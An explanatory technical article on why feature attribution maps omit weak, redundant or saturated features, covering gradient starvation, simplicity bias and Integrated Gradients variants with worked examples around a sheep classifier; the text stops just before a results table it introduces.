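# Why feature attributions omit weak evidence and overstate the most prominent features

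## What an attribution map says, and how a feature can be missing from it

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature mattered to it. Features are usually parts of the input, such as the pixels or regions of an image, the columns of a table, or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text, but they are sometimes components inside the model. The scores for one input and one output make up an attribution map, which for images is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the uses of these methods.

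Many maps show one or two dominant features, whose scores are so large that the others look negligible, and omit features the model also relies on. *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* (Chen and Sun, 2023) describes a typical case, in which the map for the class "sheep" covers the head of a photographed sheep but leaves out the legs as background. One such photograph, with a head, legs, wool and some grass, can illustrate most of the ways a feature can drop out of a map.

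### From a model and an input to a set of scores

Computing a map takes a trained model, one input and a choice of output. An image classifier produces a score for each class, so the same photograph has one map for "sheep" and a different one for "goat". Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists the usual candidates: an input of all zeros (a black image), the average of the data, a random training example, or a blurred copy of the input.

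An attribution map gives each of $d$ features a score, but there is only one prediction to divide among these $d$ unknown scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many solutions fit. Each method therefore needs its own rule for choosing one, and that rule can leave a feature out of the map.

Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the standard method Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Yet setting the first feature to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey reasonably regard both results as valid relative to their baselines, but a reader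 who sees the second result without knowing its baseline will think $x_1$ is irrelevant.

Even a good attribution map shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. A bright patch on the sheep's head could reflect the shape of the ears, the dark muzzle or the texture of the face. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes this limit as intrinsic to attribution.

### The main families of methods

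Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Path-integral methods add up such derivatives along a route from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, takes the straight line from baseline $x'$ to input $x$ and gives feature $i$ the score

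$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt,$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The score is thus the feature's distance from its baseline value multiplied by the average derivative on the route.

Class activation maps are computed from convolutional networks, image models whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the original method, which multiplies each grid by its weight in the class score and adds the results. Grad-CAM, a widely used successor, gets the weights from gradients instead, so it works with more kinds of network.

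Removal methods take away a feature and measure how the model's output changes. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), they differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they track and how they summarize the results. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added to the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The best-known version is SHAP.

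Local surrogate methods approximate the model near one input with a simpler model. LIME, the standard example, runs the original model on many altered copies of the input and fits the simpler model, typically a linear one with few terms, to the outputs. The simpler model's coefficients become the attribution scores.

In mask search, an optimizer looks for a small region with a large effect. Some versions find the smallest region whose removal destroys the output. Others find a small region that preserves the output when everything else is removed (a sufficient set).

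### Which features tend to go missing

Suppose the classifier gives the photograph a high score for "sheep". The grass is a weak feature. Sheep often stand on grass, so it carries some information, but cows, horses and footballers often stand on it too, so grass alone separates the classes poorly.

The head and the wool are redundant features if either alone is enough for the model to identify the animal. Covering one then changes the model's output little, because the other is still visible. A method that covers one region at a time can therefore score both near zero.

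Weak and redundant features look alike on an attribution map but differ statistically. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the information a feature carries about the label by itself from the information it adds once all the other features are available. A weak feature carries little information by itself. A redundant feature may carry a lot by itself but add nothing, as in the paper's example where the label equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$. A feature can also be uninformative by itself but essential in combination with another. In the paper's example of this, the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, so neither flip alone carries any information about the label, but the two together determine it completely. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measurements,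 notes that estimating what a feature adds beyond the others is much harder in practice than estimating what it carries by itself.

The legs are a shared feature. They fit a sheep, a goat and a calf about equally well, so they do little to tell these classes apart. Chen and Sun show the effect on a photograph of a bus. The map for "car" highlighted the upper part of the vehicle and the map for "train" highlighted the front, but the map for "bus" omitted both regions. They explain this as the classifier suppressing regions that would also suggest another class. Some methods are designed to leave out shared features. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) builds maps that highlight what distinguishes one class from another, and a sheep-versus-goat map of that sort would be intended to omit the legs.

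The wool can also disappear from the map because its score is spread over so much of the picture. Suppose it fills 20,000 pixels with a score of 0.00002 each, while an eye fills 100 pixels with a score of 0.003 each. The wool contributes 0.4 in total and the eye 0.3, but each eye pixel is 150 times brighter. Adding up the scores by region shows that the wool contributes more. However, the regional method XRAI, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, divides each region's total by its area, so the eye would still score far higher.

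### Why a feature is absent

If the legs are missing from the map, the simplest possibility is that the model does not use them, in which case the map is right. Training often produces models that rely on only a few of the available features, and a model may also just fit badly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Using health-survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and withheld body mass index. A score of zero for body mass index is therefore correct for that model. Making the omitted feature count would require changing the model or its training data, since another attribution method, if accurate, would also give it a score of zero.

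The legs may instead affect the output but get a low score from the method. This happens in the multiplication example above, and with gradients at a point where the output has levelled off. Less obviously, a map can miss evidence from absence. A classifier may favour "sheep" partly because there is no saddle in the picture, but an ordinary map has no saddle pixels to score. *What is Missing?* (2026) proposes computing the map for a class on images of other classes, where the absent concept is present and receives a negative score. Retraining would be wasted effort in these cases, since nothing may be wrong with the model. A different method, a different baseline, or direct queries to the model would help.

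Lastly, the legs may have a fairly high score that isn't visible on the map. The Grad-CAM procedure in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. In Chen and Sun's simplified example, a bird's head scores 130 and its tail scores 35. Dividing by the maximum turns these into 1.00 and 0.27, and any cut-off above 0.27 removes the tail from the map. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report whether they normalized, clipped, smoothed or thresholded their scores before drawing them. This problem is easy to fix by looking at the scores themselves or redrawing the map.

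It makes sense to read the raw scores first, because this takes only a minute and shows whether the display is the problem. If the score really is near zero, one can alter the legs, alone and together with other regions, and watch the output. A change suggests that the model uses the legs, though Wang and colleagues caution that removal also introduces noise, so some of the drop may come from the damage to the image. The model may still use the legs even if altering them alone changes nothing, because other regions may supply the same evidence.

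### Faithfulness, coverage and the completeness axiom

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model computes. Coverage is the share of the features used by the model that appear on the map. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers assess explanations, describes faithfulness as "nothing but the truth" and coverage as "the whole truth", and adds that the whole truth has to be balanced against keeping the explanation short. A map that shows only the sheep's head, with a correct score for it, is faithful, but its coverage is poor if the wool and legs also affected the output.

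Researchers have had more ways to measure whether the highlighted features are predictive than whether a map reveals all the predictive ones. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, concluded that attributions explain a model only partially and found no metric for how complete they are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, later proposed measuring the two properties separately. Common tests still concentrate on the top of the ranking. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines two such tests, which either keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features or remove them, then record the effect on the prediction. For a given $k$, shuffling the scores below the cut-off would not change either result.

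The word "completeness" causes trouble, because in this literature it also names an axiom that has little to do with coverage. The completeness axiom requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Suppose the "sheep" score is 0.95 for the photograph and 0.05 for a blurred version. The attribution scores must then sum to the difference, 0.90. Giving 0.90 to the head and nothing to the rest satisfies the axiom, and so does giving 0.30 each to the head, wool and legs. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) observes that rescaling even a low-quality map to the right total can make it satisfy the axiom.

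Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone using these scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the model responds to changes in a feature near the input. Even a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. As an example of this mistaken inference, they cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models and does not apply to linear ones, so it does not show that every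 such reading is wrong. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on standard datasets, and they recommend testing whether a model responds to a feature by evaluating it repeatedly on altered inputs.

### Important to the model, or informative about the label

"Feature importance" can mean how much a feature matters to a particular model's output, or how much information it carries about the label, the real-world thing the model is meant to predict. A feature that is missing under one meaning can be present under the other.

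Chen and colleagues trace the split to a choice in how Shapley values are calculated. The calculation needs the model's expected output when only some features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that usually accompany the known ones. In the mortality model, body mass index scored zero under the interventional version. It received some credit under the observational version because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model did use.

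Chen and colleagues argue that the better choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model. On data from a lending site, setting each applicant's top-ranked features to average values lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the ranking was interventional than when it was observational. A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug response has no particular interest in one fitted model. Chen and colleagues simulated such a response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

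A feature can also be important to a model without carrying any information about the label. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which two features are exact copies of each other, both unrelated to the label, and the model outputs their difference. On real data the copies cancel and the output is always zero. Shuffling one of them breaks the cancellation and raises the model's average squared error from 1 to 3, which gives that feature a clearly non-zero importance. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) starts from the principle that a feature with no information about the label cannot help to predict it, and so should not count as important. The example contradicts that conclusion when importance means importance to the model.

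## When the model itself uses only a few of the available features

Ordinary training can easily produce a classifier that actually depends only on the sheep's head, even when the wool and legs would also identify the animal.

### Why training neglects some predictive features

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a model that gives input $x$ a raw score $f(x)$, it becomes the logistic loss

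$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = y f(x).$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the model is right, and larger when it is more confident. Each training step changes a weight $w$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \sigma(-m)\, y\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model still gives to the wrong class. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the model already classifies confidently therefore has almost no effect on any weight, including the weights of features that contributed nothing to the correct answer. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) notes that the same happens with more than two classes, where the factor is the difference between the predicted probabilities and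 the correct answer.

Suppose every sheep has the feature values $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$, every goat has $-4$ and $-1$, and the model is $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with both weights starting at zero. Either feature alone separates the animals perfectly, but $x_1$ has the larger range. Its weight grows four times as fast, and each unit of weight adds four times as much to the score, so $x_1$ supplies 16/17 of the margin throughout training. When the margin reaches 5, $w_1$ is about 1.18, $w_2$ is about 0.29, and the updates are about 75 times smaller than at the start. Without $x_1$, the same amount of training would have raised $w_2$ to about 2.07. An accurate attribution for a sheep, measured from an all-zero baseline, gives 4.7 to $x_1$ and 0.3 to $x_2$.

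*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", using a case where one feature occurs in every example and another only in some. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proved that in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not make it use the vertical axis.

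A more recent proof, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), drops some of the simplifications. It covers a two-layer network trained to predict whether two coin flips differ, with a third feature, a shortcut, that agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the coin-flip rule if the shortcut were absent. In simulations with a larger $\lambda$, however, some neurons learned the rule while others kept the shortcut. This fits the formula, since examples that the shortcut gets wrong have negative margins and continue to produce large updates. Starvation is therefore worst when the dominant feature is almost always right in the training data.

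*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the networks behind language models. It argues that the updates for syntactic patterns can be so much larger that the network learns patterns related to meaning far more slowly.

### How extreme the neglect can be

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, where simplicity bias means the tendency of training to find simple models. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a small photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pairs, then replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a random image. The networks could no longer tell the classes apart when the digits were replaced, but replacing the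 photographs left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. The photographs were still easy enough to learn, since one of the same networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only photographs to learn from.

Networks can ignore complex features even when using them would improve accuracy. The photographs here are redundant features, so Shah and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, with one simple feature that could predict at most 95% of labels and many complex ones that could each predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and had a test accuracy of about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

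These datasets make the bias easy to see, but they may also exaggerate it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Ordinary photographs do not come in two separable halves, one of them trivial. Even on the digit-and-photograph task, networks may not always neglect the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use them, based on treating the top-ranked components of its spectral analysis as the most important features.

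### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated predictivity from availability, which the earlier experiments had mixed. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from two features, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut whose predictivity and amplification they varied. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied on the amplified one more than the optimal classifier did. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive, for instance when its predictivity was 0.85 and it was amplified 64 times. The bias was larger in deeper networks.

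Linear models showed little bias of this kind, unlike in the sheep-and-goat example, because Hermann and colleagues used noisy features. With noisy features, a linear model keeps making errors, and those errors keep correcting its weights until they are close to optimal. In the sheep-and-goat example, either feature fits the data perfectly, so there are no errors to correct the initial imbalance.

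In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and found that a standard image network relied too heavily on a larger circle even when the square was more predictive. They also trained networks to classify birds and varied how well the background predicted the class. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background or its colour reduced the problem. An attribution map that highlights mostly the grass and little of the sheep may therefore correctly describe a model that learned from images of small sheep in large fields.

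A feature's availability and its correlation with the correct label are harder to separate outside controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as that correlation increased.

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Using a given feature costs

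$$L + N D$$

bits, where $L$ is the length of the model that extracts it, $N$ is the number of examples and $D$ is the average number of extra bits each label needs because the model is imperfect. A complex but accurate feature has a high $L$ and a low $D$, so it pays off only when $N$ is large. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. As the training set grew, networks moved gradually from colour, the simpler clue, to the shape of the digit. In another version, with a more predictive but complicated watermark, they moved from the shape to the watermark. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the switches happened had a correlation of 0.976. Simplicity bias is therefore better understood as a preference that enough data can overcome than as a fixed limit on what networks learn.

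### Confidence on 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found very small sufficient sets of pixels in natural photographs. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and masked each image's pixels one by one, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until 5% were left. One network correctly classified 92.5% of the full test images and 92.5% of these remnants, but its accuracy was 10%, the chance rate, when the 5% of pixels were chosen at random. Four people shown similar remnants identified 19% of them. Carter and colleagues use "overinterpretation" to mean this confidence in patterns that contain nothing a person would recognize as the object.

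A model can use more of its input than it needs for a confident answer. For example, a classifier that answers "sheep" if it detects a head, wool or legs uses all three, although the head alone is enough. *Comprehensive Attribution* (Zhang, Lee and Wang, 2024), which trains a model jointly with a component that selects its pixels, therefore goes too far in citing Carter and colleagues' result as showing that models use only 5% of the input. Carter and colleagues also found that the location of the sufficient pixels depended partly on the search. A second search method found different sufficient pixels for CIFAR-10 networks, and for one network the first method's pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how it broke ties.

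Carter and colleagues also trained new networks from scratch on the 5% remnants. These reached about the same accuracy on remnants of the test images, while networks trained on random pixels reached 50%. They take this as evidence that the remnants contain real statistical patterns. This is plausible, but the search chose pixels according to the class that the original network predicted, so the positions of the surviving pixels may indicate the class regardless of their colours. Either way, the result shows what a new network can learn from the remnants, not which pixels the original network used on whole images.

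Still, these experiments are a good reason not to reject an attribution map just because it looks sparse or strange. The model may need very little of the input, and the part it needs may make no sense to a person.

### Testing whether a feature is used

Because other regions can stand in for an altered one, a test of whether the model uses the legs has to alter features together as well as singly. Suppose two classifiers give the following probabilities of "sheep" for the same photograph, whose map shows the head but not the legs:

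| Change to the photograph | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Legs altered | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Head altered | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Head and legs altered | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Altering the legs alone has no effect on either classifier. Altering the head alone leaves both fairly confident, so each must use some other evidence, which could be the wool. Only the last row distinguishes them. Classifier A uses the legs when the head is unavailable, so a map that gives the legs no score omits evidence the classifier can use. Classifier B shows no sign of using the legs, but it might use them if the wool were also altered, and ruling this out would require testing that combination. With many features, testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

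Recording the raw score as well as the probability or predicted class is helpful because a small effect may not show in a probability close to 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues checked the scores for this reason. They also replaced a feature with the same feature from a random image, which avoids blank patches that may never have appeared in the model's training data, though an arbitrary swap in an ordinary photograph can look unnatural too. Across a dataset, one can shuffle a feature among the test images and measure the drop in accuracy, as Marty and colleagues did.

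Another common approach is to make two features point to different classes. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut by the model's performance on such conflicting examples. This identifies the feature that prevails, but the model may still use the other. Pezeshki and colleagues give an example with coloured digits. The colour usually matched the label in training and was usually reversed in the test. A network with ordinary training got 23.9% of the test digits right, so it mostly followed the colour. A network trained with their remedy got 67.2%, so it had also learned the shapes. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, which shows that both had learned the colour.

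### Training a model to use more features

That remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores. This restrains the dominant feature so that the model can learn others. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender, it raised accuracy for blond men, the rarest group, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. For networks that combine several kinds of data, *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) found that a separate training signal for each kind kept the network learning from the weaker kind after the dominant one had fitted the shared objective.

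A more direct approach is to damage the dominant features during training. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp, 2021) introduces COLUMBUS, a method that computes an attribution map at each training step, corrupts the highest-scoring pixels or internal features, and trains the model on what is left. The corrupted share starts at zero and gradually increases. Frikha and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than 18 competing methods. Their example maps for the trained model include a horse's back and muzzle and a dog's legs and tail, which the ordinary model's maps omit. Researchers have used a related technique, erasing image regions, to enlarge class activation maps. COLUMBUS relies on attribution maps to find the dominant features, so it may leave intact a feature that the model uses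 but the maps miss.

Combining several networks into an ensemble sometimes helps. Carter and colleagues' ensembles needed more pixels than single networks to make a confident prediction, probably because each network had learned different pixel patterns. Shah and colleagues' ensembles still did not respond to any of the complex features, probably because all the networks had learned the same simple feature. Carter and colleagues also dropped a random 20% of pixels in training and testing. This enlarged the sufficient sets and raised one network's accuracy on corrupted images from 69% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 92.5% to 91.0%.

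Using more features does not always improve a model, because some of them may be unreliable. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can protect a model from overfitting. The watermark in Marty and colleagues' experiment was the kind of clue that fails on new data.

All of these methods produce a different model. If the retrained sheep classifier's map highlights legs, that does not mean the original used them, or that the original's map was wrong to omit them. Finding out why the original classifier made a particular decision still requires testing the original.

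## Saturation: why gradients vanish for features that matter

A classifier may rely heavily on the sheep's wool and still have almost no gradient there if its output has levelled off, a state called saturation. The gradient measures only how much the output responds to a small change in a feature, not how much the feature has already contributed.

### A large contribution with a small gradient

The model $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ has a single feature. As $x$ increases from a baseline of 0 to the input value of 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and the feature accounts for the whole rise. But the derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 to 0.034. Using the gradient at the input as the feature's contribution would therefore attribute only about 3% of the rise to it.

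Saturation can hide the strongest evidence in an input. For $f = 1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, the first feature contributes 0.993 and the second contributes 0.1. Their gradients are 0.034 and 0.1, so a gradient map shows the weaker feature as about three times as important as the stronger one.

The gradient can also be exactly zero. Neural networks commonly contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although returning $x$ to its baseline of 0 would lower the output by 1. Changing the display cannot reveal this feature, because its score is zero rather than small.

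Converting scores to probabilities flattens the output further. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) that the gradient of a class probability $p$ includes the gradient of the raw class score multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. Using the raw score avoids the factor, but the raw score can level off too. When Miglani and colleagues gradually faded in a photograph of a harvester from a plain grey image, the raw score for "harvester" rose mostly in the first third of the fade and then barely changed.

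### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the gradient at the input alone by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline. Its formula follows from the chain rule. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, each feature $i$ moves at the rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, g_i(t),$$

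where $g_i(t)$ is again the derivative with respect to feature $i$ at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt.$$

Each term on the right belongs to one feature, and Integrated Gradients uses that term as the feature's score. The completeness axiom follows immediately.

In the exponential example, the score is $\int_0^1 5e^{-5t}\,dt = 1 - e^{-5} = 0.993$, the full contribution. The weak feature gets its correct 0.1. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, again the full change in the output. (Walker and colleagues print 2, but that would require a slope of 1 along the whole path.)

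Software approximates the integral with a finite number of gradients, which can lose part of a score. In the exponential example, ten evenly spaced gradients, each taken at the end of its step, give 0.77 instead of 0.993, and 200 give 0.98. The loss occurs because the output changes fastest near the baseline, where a coarse sum takes few samples. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output reveals this error.

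### Noise from the flat parts of the path

A flat stretch, where the output barely changes, can still add large scores to the map, because completeness constrains only their sum. Suppose that brightening one pixel would raise the output and brightening its neighbour would lower it by the same amount. Brightening both together leaves the output flat, while the two pixels build up large scores with opposite signs.

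Miglani and colleagues measured the effect on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They split each path at the point where the raw score had completed 90% of its rise. On average, this point came 28% of the way along the path for the network Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The rest of the path accounted for only a tenth of the rise, but the absolute scores gathered there added up to about 2.5 times those from the earlier part for Inception-v3, and 1.8 times for the other two. Noise of this size affects weak features most, because a small genuine score is hard to tell apart from it.

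*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the straight path may produce some of the noise because it adds fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, which can cause erratic gradients and speckled maps. The paper proposes adding the large shapes first.

Miglani and colleagues' remedy, Split IG, discards everything after the 90% point. To test it, they removed pixels from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates pixels that matter from pixels that don't. Split IG raised the area from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, from 0.146 to 0.171 for ResNet-50 and from 0.128 to 0.142 for VGG-19. Its maps also changed less when the input changed slightly.

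The cut can remove real contributions along with the noise. In the two-feature example, the output reaches 90% of its rise 53% of the way along the path. Split IG therefore gives the saturating feature 0.931, a loss of 6%, and the weak feature 0.053, a loss of 47%. The weak feature loses a much larger share when the integration stops early because it contributes steadily along the whole path.

Integrated Decision Gradients, Walker and colleagues' method, replaces the sharp cut with a weight. It multiplies each gradient by $df/dt$, the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so completely flat stretches contribute nothing. In the same example, the saturating feature scores 2.60 and the weak one 0.11, a ratio of 24, compared with 17 under Split IG and 10 under Integrated Gradients. A map scaled to its maximum would therefore show the weak feature more faintly than under either of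 those methods.

The formula from Walker and colleagues implies that the scores add up to $\int_0^1 (df/dt)^2\,dt$, which is 2.71 in this example, while the output rises by only 1.09. This contradicts their statement that the method keeps the completeness axiom if the output never falls along the path. The scores can still rank features, but their sizes are not shares of the output.

Guided IG keeps all the gradients but changes the path. According to *FRInGe* (2026), it moves the features with the smallest derivatives first, which helps the path avoid saturated stretches. In the two-feature example, the features contribute separately, so every path gives the same scores of 0.993 and 0.1, and the weak feature gets full credit. When features interact, the scores can depend on the path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, object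 that steering away from large gradients may discard useful information as well as noise.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input. This evens out erratic gradients, but it does little about saturation if all the copies lie on the same plateau. In the ReLU example, the average gradient at $x = 2$ stays at zero unless the noise pushes some copies below 1. Myana and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet networks. On all six, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped the labelled objects better, but its ranking of pixels predicted the networks' responses less well.

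### A black pixel on a black baseline

Because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a feature equal to its baseline value scores zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, so a sheep's black muzzle would disappear from the map even if the classifier depended on it. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, show this with a photograph of a Doberman, where the dog's black coat gets no credit and the white background does. In a handwritten 5 drawn in white on black, no pixel outside the strokes can get a nonzero score, although the gap on the lower left helps distinguish a 5 from a 6.

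Taking more steps, cutting the path off earlier or weighting the gradients differently cannot fix this, because all of these keep the same multiplier. Guided IG has the same problem. Its path keeps each feature between its baseline value and its input value, so a pixel never changes if those two values are equal.

Expected IG addresses the fault by using many training images as baselines and averaging the resulting maps. A black pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in most of these images, so it can get a score. However, the paths are still straight lines and still cross saturated regions. Zhuo and Ge also object that a randomly chosen image may have little to do with the input, so that subtracting it from the input adds irrelevant contrasts.

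The choice of baselines matters more than their number. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues draw baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026). They prove that this amounts to weighting the gradients along the path, and that uniform sampling cuts the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. But a pixel black at both ends of the line is black everywhere on it, so it still scores zero. Uniform sampling also gives the most weight to gradients near the input, where saturation is usually worst. In the exponential example, it reduces the score from 0.993 to 0.192, so the score shrinks proportionally more than the noise does.

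Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², changes both the baseline and the path. It takes a reference image from another class and alters the input in small steps to bring the network's internal representation of it closer to that of the reference. The altered images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit with $f = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3, 3)$. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though $x_2$ would keep the output at 2 if $x_1$ fell to zero. IG² lowers both features along a path that ends at $(0, 1)$ and gives both a nonzero score.

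The resulting map depends on the reference. If the reference is a goat, the search doesn't need to change the sheep's legs much, because they already fit a goat, so the legs may get a low score. Using a horse or a bus as the reference could produce a different map.

Myana and colleagues' method drops the multiplier. At each step along the path, it divides the change in output among the pixels according to their squared gradients. A black pixel can therefore get a score, and flat stretches of the path contribute almost nothing because the output barely changes there. But the shares come from a softmax, which is never exactly zero, so even a pixel that the model ignores gets some credit, and a non-zero score doesn't show that the model uses the pixel.

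### What the repairs gain in tests

Insertion and deletion tests allow a rough comparison. Insertion restores pixels to a degraded image in order of their scores, and deletion removes them from the original in the same order. The figures below are areas under the curves of model confidence on ImageNet. A good ranking has high insertion values and low deletion values. The three studies used different networks and settings, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

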